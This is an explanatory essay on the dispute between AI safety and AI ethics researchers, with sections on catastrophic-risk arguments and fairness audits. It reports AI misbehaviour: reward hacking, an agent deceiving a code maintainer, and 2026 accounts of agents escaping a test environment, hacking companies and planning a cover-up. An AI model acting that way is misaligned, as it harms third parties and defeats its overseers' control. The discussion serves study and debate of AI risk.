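# The dispute over what AI safety is, and how researchers divide over harm from AI

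## What AI safety and AI ethics mean, and how they grew apart

AI safety and AI ethics are two bodies of research that both aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI safety have mostly studied how an AI system could act against its designers' intentions, with special attention to systems more capable than today's. Researchers in AI ethics have mostly studied what AI systems already do to particular people, such as an applicant whom a bank's software turns down. The two groups have often been at odds, even though they could divide the work between them. Some ethics researchers regard talk of future catastrophe as a distraction, and some safety researchers regard present harms as the smaller problem. The conflict stems partly from the groups' different origins and partly from vocabulary.

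### The terms

*AI safety*, in its broadest sense, is research and policy work on preventing harm from AI. People disagree about which kinds of harm it covers, so anyone who defines it more narrowly is taking a side.

*AI ethics* is research on the moral and social effects of AI, centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and documented harms. A typical case would be hospital software that ranks patients for extra care and places one ethnic group too low.

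*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. It can fail in small ways. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to flatter them.

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as an AI system helping a small group to make and release a pathogen that kills millions. The narrower term *existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The pandemic probably wouldn't count as existential, because the survivors could rebuild, but AI systems taking permanent control of the world's institutions would, even if nobody died.

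### From Friendly AI to a cleaning robot

AI safety research began with speculation about future machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would eventually be able to make themselves more intelligent. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe how an improved machine would find further improvements, in a loop that would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

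Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, at first treated this as a design problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked what goals and cognitive architecture would make a human-level or superhuman mind benevolent, and how far its psychology would differ from a person's. In a later chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he argued that the greatest danger was that people wrongly believed they understood AI. He also conceded that nobody had the data to quantify the risk. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

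*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave machine-learning researchers practical problems to work on, which earlier writing had not done. The six researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately kept their distance from what they called the "futurist community". They wrote that extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They focused instead on accidents, meaning cases where a designer had an objective in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Their running example was an office cleaning robot.

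Amodei and colleagues listed five problems and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path (a negative side effect), and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision (reward hacking). Second, the designer may know what success looks like but be unable to check for it often. A cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and set aside a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). Third, even with the right objective, the robot may cause harm because of how it learns. A robot experimenting with ways of mopping must not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and methods it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, where conditions differ from those of its training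 (distributional shift).

These were research problems because someone could propose a fix and find out how it fails. The obvious way to discourage a robot from causing side effects is to subtract a penalty from its reward, *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its state at the start, *s*₀. But this gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing could then cause harm. Amodei and colleagues discuss several similar ideas, including limiting an agent's influence over its surroundings, as measured by a standard quantity from information theory. But by that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent only one bit of influence,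 because the agent can only press it or not.

Amodei and colleagues said they "strongly support" work on privacy, security and fairness, and expected it to overlap with theirs. But they filed fairness under related problems and gave it one line. They could have treated it as a safety problem, because a hiring program that its maker meant to be neutral but that rejects women fits their definition of an accident quite well.

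Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, identify a different weakness. They compared three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Under the 2016 scheme this looks like unsafe exploration with an absent supervisor, and the engineering answer would be to add a supervisor. Uber already had one, and managers could review how the drivers behaved, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that they "rarely did so" and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe also discuss a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too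 general to help a doctor. They conclude that safety research needs a *sociotechnical* frame, which treats an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

These few selected cases, which come from systems with little autonomy, show that a list of technical faults can miss the fault an accident investigator would identify. They don't establish how often such faults cause accidents.

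### From biased data to two conferences

AI ethics research began with concern about decisions that computers were already making. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces the concern about bias in data-driven systems to the data-mining community of the mid-2000s and, further back, to earlier work on bias in computer systems. The concern grew faster because the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of racial inequality in software that US courts used in pretrial decisions, and because legal scholars argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law.

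The researchers who took this up soon found that "fair" has several meanings, some of which are incompatible. In an invented example, a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people would reoffend, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 such people in group B, or 5%. As long as the tool makes mistakes and the underlying rates differ, no program can equalise all three figures. Somebody has to make a moral and legal judgement about which inequality matters most. This partly explains why many lawyers and social scientists joined this field, while the safety field, in those years, mostly did not attract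 them.

The community behind a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning founded a full conference after more than four years of running the workshop. According to ACM FAccT, the organisers expected more than 450 people at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. They gave one of two best-paper awards to a study of software that screens calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The volume of papers, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), opens with keynotes by Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, and Deborah Hellman, a professor of law. It also includes *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, on the unequal accuracy of commercial software that guesses gender from faces. ACM RESPECT's *AI Statement* cites *Gender Shades* alongside books on race and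 technology. The conference was first called FAT*. It joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and became FAccT after the 2020 meeting. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, 2022) calls it the central venue for scholars in the area.

Three weeks before that first meeting, the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had opened another new conference in New Orleans, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Its founders listed value alignment, bias, regulation and lost jobs together as reasons for holding it. It sold out, with over 300 people, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). The conference's *Program Guide* (2018) shows a mix of sponsors and topics that looks odd now. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life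 Institute, and the public opening panel was about superhuman intelligence. On the Friday morning, an hour on value alignment, including a paper on AI systems that resist correction, was followed immediately by an hour on bias and fairness, in the same room and with the same chair.

So in 2018 the two fields could still share a programme, but they already worked differently. Dean and colleagues, who observe that the fields "lack a common origin", argue that they differ in what they treat as a solution. Safety researchers hoped to build a machine that learns what people want by watching them, so that its designer would not have to decide which values are right. Fairness researchers tried to make computers meet standards that institutions already profess, such as non-discrimination, and this meant arguing openly about those standards. In 2021 AI safety still had no conference of its own, and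 its researchers met in workshops at the large machine-learning conferences and at a few specialised labs.

### The two letters of 2023

The quarrel reached the general public in the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The institute dates the letter 22 March, though it became public on 28 March. Fortune (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped found the institute. It counted over 1,100 early signers, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed on 29 March, according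 to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The number of signers later reached 31,810.

The letter's drafters drew on both traditions. They asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. Their first footnote lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* directly below "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. If the drafters meant this as a conciliatory gesture, it failed. Within three days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which rejected the letter as a distraction from harms that companies were already causing.

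On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept the text short so that people could voice a severe worry without having to agree on anything else. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Bengio and his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. Seven years earlier, Amodei had been first author of the paper that advised against arguing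 from extreme scenarios. One of his co-authors on that paper, John Schulman, also signed the statement.

The one-sentence extinction statement did not mention present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does call it "crucial" to address the damage that AI is already doing, but few people who read the statement will have read the release.

A third statement followed in June and got much less attention. VentureBeat reported it from the FAccT conference in Chicago, a few weeks after the extinction statement. Its signers pointed to years of research on biased and inaccurate systems and asked policymakers to use the tools that research had produced. The signatures on these statements don't divide researchers cleanly into two groups. ACM FAccT lists at least 250 signers, including Gebru and Buolamwini, but also David Krueger, who had first suggested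 the one-sentence form of the extinction statement, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at Edinburgh, signed both this statement and the extinction statement.

### Why the labels mislead

Writers often separate the two groups by whether they focus on "long-term" or "near-term" risks. That distinction was never very exact, and it has become less accurate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. His estimate may be wrong, but the harm he describes would fall on people alive today. Milder versions of the failures that safety researchers fear have also already happened. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI got out of a closed test environment and broke into other organisations' servers.

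The word "ethics" doesn't clearly separate the two fields either. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the two founding figures of the safety line, begin their handbook chapter on the ethics of artificial intelligence with a bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination. They then discuss the safety of machines near human intelligence, and then machines beyond it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also has a part on AI safety, which includes the cleaning robot example. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, is an ethical doctrine, and what people living today owe to people not yet born is a question in moral philosophy.

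In ordinary speech, "safety" covers any harm. A parent can ask whether a chatbot is safe for a child, for example, without thinking of human extinction. The sharpest critics of the pause letter also use the word this way. Gebru and colleagues want companies to bear the burden of making tools that are "safe to use", and the FAccT signers speak of a "safer technological future". Dean and colleagues advise that the names of these fields "ought not be taken too seriously". That is sound advice for reading the research, but it is harder to follow when a government institute or a grant programme has "AI safety" in its title, because somebody then has to decide which work qualifies.

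Beneath the labels, researchers hold three positions. Some want AI safety to centre on catastrophic and existential harm, because nobody could undo such harm. Others start from the harms that AI already causes, because those have known victims and regulators can hold the responsible companies to account now. A third group wants AI safety to be one field that covers every harm from AI, large or small, present or future.

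## The case for a field centred on catastrophic risk

Researchers who want AI safety to centre on catastrophe mostly accept that AI already harms people. They argue that one possible harm is so large and irreversible that some people should work on nothing else. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) gives the basic case as two premises: people may soon build machines far more capable than themselves, and such machines may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. The full argument also needs a premise about oversight and another about failures that nobody can undo.

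### The argument, premise by premise

Häggström thinks machines can in principle outdo humans at any mental work needed to gain control of the world, because evolution produced the human brain by a crude search that is unlikely to have found the best possible design. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that computers seldom stay long at the human level. The Go program AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of the game and three days later was stronger than any human player. When machines will overtake humans is harder to argue from first principles. Häggström notes that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 centred on mid-century, and that by 2024 people around the leading labs often expected it within ten years.

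Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all wanted to. One narrow ability, such as copying itself quickly, might be enough. A virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that copied themselves fast enough could overwhelm a civilisation in the same way. This makes the first premise easier to believe, because it doesn't require a machine that is better than people at everything.

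Such a system would be far less dangerous if it reliably aimed at what people want. Häggström gives two reasons to doubt that it would. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a machine could be brilliant and aim only at making paperclips. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. Whether a machine aims at paperclips or at mathematical proofs, it will do better if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents people from changing its goal. A machine doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal, as MIRI illustrates with the chess program Stockfish, which keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does.

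A modern AI system's goals could go wrong because developers do not write them directly. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can tell what the system's goals are by inspecting those numbers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, compare this process with evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) retells their example. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, so their descendants like sugar. Those descendants then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, a system trained to win people's approval might end up pursuing something that only coincided with approval during training.

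This second premise is the least well supported. The two theses describe what a machine with a fixed, far-reaching goal would have reason to do, but they don't show that training produces machines with such goals. In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) therefore describe the argument as holding only "under certain assumptions".

If people could spot a bad goal in time, they could correct it. Developers now steer AI systems partly by having people rate answers and training the systems to earn higher ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent machine to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*, Forbes Australia). Paul Christiano,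 who helped invent the rating method, told the same audience about a test of Anthropic's model Claude. An agent running on the model had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and a human maintainer stood in the way. A second agent then posed as an ordinary user and argued that the code was reasonable. People discovered this deception, but the worry is that a system could become too good at deceiving for people to detect it.

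The last premise is that some failures would leave nobody able to try again. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Critch and Krueger therefore expect that if machines changed the planet and nobody could stop them, the changes would probably eventually cross some limit that matters to people but not to machines. Christiano fears a takeover even if everybody survives it, because people would no longer decide their own future. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who tried to stop such systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

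Each of the four premises depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Two people who both think every premise is at least as likely as not can therefore differ about tenfold on the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the conclusion 66% (0.9⁴), while someone who gives each 50% gives it about 6%.

### Why its advocates want a separate field

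Critch and Krueger think ordinary safety research may not deal with the problem, though someone could accept all four premises and expect that it will. They therefore distinguish safety from *existential safety*. In *Some AI research areas*, Critch uses "AI safety" in its broadest sense, which covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligences. Existential safety is the part of AI safety concerned with risks morally at least as grave as human extinction, and Critch objects to colleagues who use the two terms as synonyms.

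In 2020 Critch and Krueger judged that no AI system then in use posed an existential risk. A method that made self-driving cars safe might still help later if it also worked on much more powerful systems, but if it did not, it could create "a false sense of security". They want researchers to ask which of today's techniques will carry over to those systems, which a company with a product to sell this year has little reason to ask.

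Yudkowsky and Soares make the point most forcefully in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on their book's website. They divide time at the moment when AI systems become able to kill everyone. Developers can test their methods only before that moment, but the methods have to work after it. Similarly, a colleague's good behaviour as mock dictator of your town would tell you little about whether he would abuse power as dictator of your country, because the townspeople could still throw him out. Developers might try to trick a weaker AI system into believing that it had a real chance to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system weak enough to be fooled is not the kind anyone is worried about.

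How much this matters depends on how fast AI abilities grow. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can test a method on a system very similar to the next one it has to control. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *The Problem* objects that MIRI's case relies on a very fast transition. A gradual transition would still leave the difficulty of a first system that could win, but that system would be much more similar to the ones on which developers had already tested their methods.

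Critch adds that when any single run of an AI operation could cause a disaster, each run must be extremely safe if people run the operation many times. For even a 55% chance of no disaster in a million runs, each run must be about 99.99994% safe. A method that fails once in 10,000 runs may be good enough for a customer-service chatbot, whose mistakes are usually minor, but it would cause about a hundred disasters in a million runs of the riskier operation.

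The other argument for a separate field is neglect. An extra researcher usually achieves more where few people are working, because easier discoveries remain. One early count, in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, lists 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of whom the writer knew to be full-time. The field has grown a great deal since, so the argument now rests on safety's small share of the resources going into AI. The researcher Owain Evans told BetaKit, in *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, that a lot of resources go into making AI powerful and "a lot less is going into safety". Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives a reason the imbalance could last: any company that spends more on safety than its rivals risks falling behind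 them.

The essay on the academic contribution challenges the neglect argument. If some university work on current systems will help with future ones, then many more people are working on the problem than the counts include. A reader commenting on the essay gave that view roughly a 30% chance, but thought it likelier that alignment needs "really focused attention" and that researchers with other aims will miss the core problems. Neither the essay nor the comment offers a way to measure how much the university work will help.

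Critch's own ratings also complicate the argument from neglect. He gave ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much they help existential safety, and he calls the scores "entirely subjective". Research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, a standard topic in AI safety, got 1. He also expected it to be hardly neglected by 2030, because companies need reliable products and will pay for that work anyway. Fairness got 6 and accountability got 8. He reasons that governments can more easily demand something of companies once researchers have shown that it is technically possible, as fairness research already has. The argument from neglect therefore supports research that companies won't fund, which by Critch's reckoning includes some AI ethics.

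### A small chance of a vast loss

The argument for priority rests on a calculation of expected harm, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. In an example with invented numbers, a catastrophe has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, and faulty medical software is certain to kill 100,000. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 80 million lives, 800 times the loss from the software.

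That comparison leaves out whether research would help, so a funder can't yet base a decision on it. Suppose the funder can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same. The first would fix half of the faulty software and save 50,000 people. The second would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of catastrophe. The expected number of lives it saves is *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *L* is the number of lives at stake.

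| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Research removes 1/100 of the risk | Research removes 1/1,000 | Research removes 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 1% | 800,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 8,000,000 | 800,000 | 80,000 |

The catastrophe programme saves more people than the software programme's 50,000 in six of the nine cases and fewer in the other three. The two programmes save the same number when *p* × *r* is 1 in 160,000. A tenfold error in *p* changes the result as much as a tenfold error in *r*, but people argue far more about *p*, the probability of catastrophe, than about *r*, how much research reduces it. *r* is at least as hard to know, and it could be negative. Critch and Krueger warn that none of the 29 research directions they discuss is guaranteed to help, and a programme that gave false reassurance would do more damage the more likely the catastrophe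 was. The result also depends on how many faults the software programme can fix. If it could fix all of them, it would save 100,000 people, which is more than the catastrophe programme saves in the three cases where the table shows 80,000.

The example also favours catastrophe because it counts only deaths. It leaves out harms such as a biased program wrongly refusing someone a loan.

If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, *L* rises about 126-fold, and the catastrophe programme wins in all nine cases, including the one in which research removes a ten-thousandth of a 0.1% risk. A longtermist may welcome that result, but others will distrust a method whose answer now hardly depends on how likely the danger is or whether the research works.

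### Where members of the camp disagree

Anyone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% can justify working on it by the expected harm to people alive today, without counting future generations. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most of them was an AI accident. Critch and Krueger chose extinction as their subject partly because almost everyone can agree that human survival matters, whatever they think about the distant future. Some researchers in the field do appeal to the future. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, worries about an event that could destroy "the entire future" and everything the human species might do with it.

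The members are much further apart on the odds and on what research can do. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments step in soon and forcefully. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They want a worldwide ban on building it. As Adler points out in his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they think the problem can be solved, but that people would need many attempts and will get only one. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution in time. In the table's terms, its *p* is very high and its *r* is close to zero. So the people most convinced of the danger make a strong case for a ban but a rather weak one for a research field on its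 own.

Yoshua Bengio used to dismiss such warnings. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) blames "motivated reasoning", saying he believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved. He now proposes an AI system with no goals of its own, which would only make honest predictions about the world and could help to check more dangerous systems. Fortune (2026) described this in January as the source of a new optimism. He is not hopeful about the companies, which he told the UN Security Council in September "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Bengio thinks developers could build a capable system without goals, but MIRI holds that solving long, difficult problems is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. If MIRI is right, a machine without goals would not be much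 use against a powerful one that has them.

People inside the AI companies tend to give lower odds of catastrophe and to expect more from research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called himself "relatively an optimist" while putting the chance that things go really badly at 25%, according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is gloomier. In *Paul Christiano*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI systems will work out the solution as they improve. MIRI calls such plans unsound because they rely on systems that nobody has yet aligned. Carlsmith takes a middle view in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He concedes that developers cannot safely test the behaviour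 that matters most, but argues that they can learn a great deal from experiments on AI behaviour, especially if AI systems do much of the work.

Other sympathetic writers are even more hopeful. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls Yudkowsky and Soares's core argument "much weaker" than they claim. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that alignment is perhaps 10–20% done and says the outlook is better than it was five years ago because of the properties of language models, though its author doubts that the work will be finished in time.

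Critch disagrees about what the field should study. Most alignment research concerns one person and one AI system. He thinks success there would not be enough, because many systems, each doing what its owner wants, could together cause a disaster that no owner chose.

Some members now expect the danger very soon. Christiano told his Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells reports that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk for the coming year was nearer 10% than 1%, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time unless the industry slows down. These are one man's judgements, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and that he cited hundreds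 of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Mathematical skill is some evidence of a system's general ability but little evidence of its goals. Hinton, who has at various times put the danger at 10%, 20% and more than 50%, has called such figures "just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

A three-year horizon would also change what kind of field makes sense, because a doctoral student who began work on existential safety today would probably finish after the period that worries Christiano most.

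## The case for starting from harms that AI already causes

The practical argument for starting from documented harms is that people who work on them can often find out whether the work helps. The case for funding research on catastrophe depended on two numbers that nobody can measure, the probability of the catastrophe and the fraction of the risk that research would remove. For a present harm, researchers can often measure the equivalents by counting the people a faulty program has wronged, then counting again after the company changes the program.

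There is also a political argument about who should make decisions about AI. When Gebru and colleagues answered the pause letter in 2023, they listed harms they thought it ignored: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions, but they did not want to leave them to academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" either. They wanted a say for immigrants whom governments watch at "digital border walls", artists whose work companies have taken, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what the models produce. These people know about harms that an engineer may never notice. The argument holds however capable AI becomes, because who controls the systems will matter even more if they turn out to be as powerful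 as their makers hope.

### Data, institutions and incentives

People who hold this view usually share the sociotechnical diagnosis that Raji and Dobbe applied to the Uber crash. They think a system with a harmless goal can still do harm because of the data it learned from, the institution that uses it or the incentives of the company that sells it, whereas researchers who fear catastrophe look first for a wrong goal in the system itself. Language models learn from the internet, which "represents hegemonic views", as Gebru said on Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), so a model can repeat a prejudice that none of its developers holds. Institutions make this worse when they trust a system too much. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic writes that overstated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care, and that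 people who don't know the technology tend to accept its answers even when they are wrong.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru audited programs that guess gender from faces. Developers usually tested such programs on a standard collection of photos and reported the share they got right. Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% of the people in one of these collections and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a program could fail on darker faces and still score well.

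So they made their own collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They sorted the portraits by sex and by skin type, using a six-step scale from dermatology, and had a dermatologist settle the skin labels. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, and counted the mistakes for each group. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding programs from Amazon and Kairos.

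| Share of faces each program got wrong | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

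IBM's program made one mistake among 385 lighter-skinned men and 94 among 271 darker-skinned women. Tossing a coin would have produced about 136 mistakes among those women. IBM's error rate for the whole collection was about 12%, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not have known which groups the program got wrong most often.

By the second audit, all three companies named in the first had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, were making about as many mistakes as the others had made the year before. So the fault was fixable, and publicity seems to have given the companies a reason to fix it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and the named companies could have tuned their programs to the kind of portrait used in the audits.

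Later findings concerned how people use such programs as well as how accurate they are. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs that match one photo of a face to another, which is a different task from guessing gender. Many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, though some of the most accurate showed hardly any difference. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who is Black, for a theft he had not committed, after such a program matched his driving-licence photo to a shop's security video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. A more accurate program makes that kind of mistake rarer, but the rule on arrests protects people even when the program is inaccurate. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature for guessing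 gender.

### From studying harms to criticising AI safety

Gebru, whom Google had dismissed in 2020, also criticised AI safety itself. Her Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) argued that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, was driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems", ironically in the name of safety. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) recounts that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, so people who wanted AI to be in responsible hands ended up with three companies racing each other.

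In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, extended the criticism in the journal First Monday. They asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle almost any mental task, and traced the ambition to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance the human body and mind with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to fill space with posthuman minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

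According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres drew on the movements' own writings, investigative reporting on their finances and histories of eugenics in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They concluded that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, that the later movements kept the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ, and that members of these movements expect AGI to bring either utopia or doom. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the two say that the result is systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders of these systems use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

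Critics of AI safety often make four claims together: that its scenarios are speculative, that its ideology is objectionable, that its warnings serve AI companies, and that those warnings shift responsibility from the companies to machines. Each claim could be true even if the others were false.

### How speculative the scenarios are

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this claim most strongly, in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeats the book's verdict that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin, or "even nonexistent". Seymour thinks the theory behind the scenarios is confused, because a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that a model has a goal as shorthand for what it regularly does, but in his view those who predict doom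 treat that goal as a real cause of what the model does, one that could lead to further goals such as staying switched on.

Events in the summer of 2026 weakened this objection. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a report by outside investigators, about 1,200 agents took part. They planned the attack, and then a cover-up, on message boards they had built. Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. The harm to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents had goals in Seymour's sense. They kept working towards something that nobody had authorised, which is all that MIRI's argument from the chess program requires.

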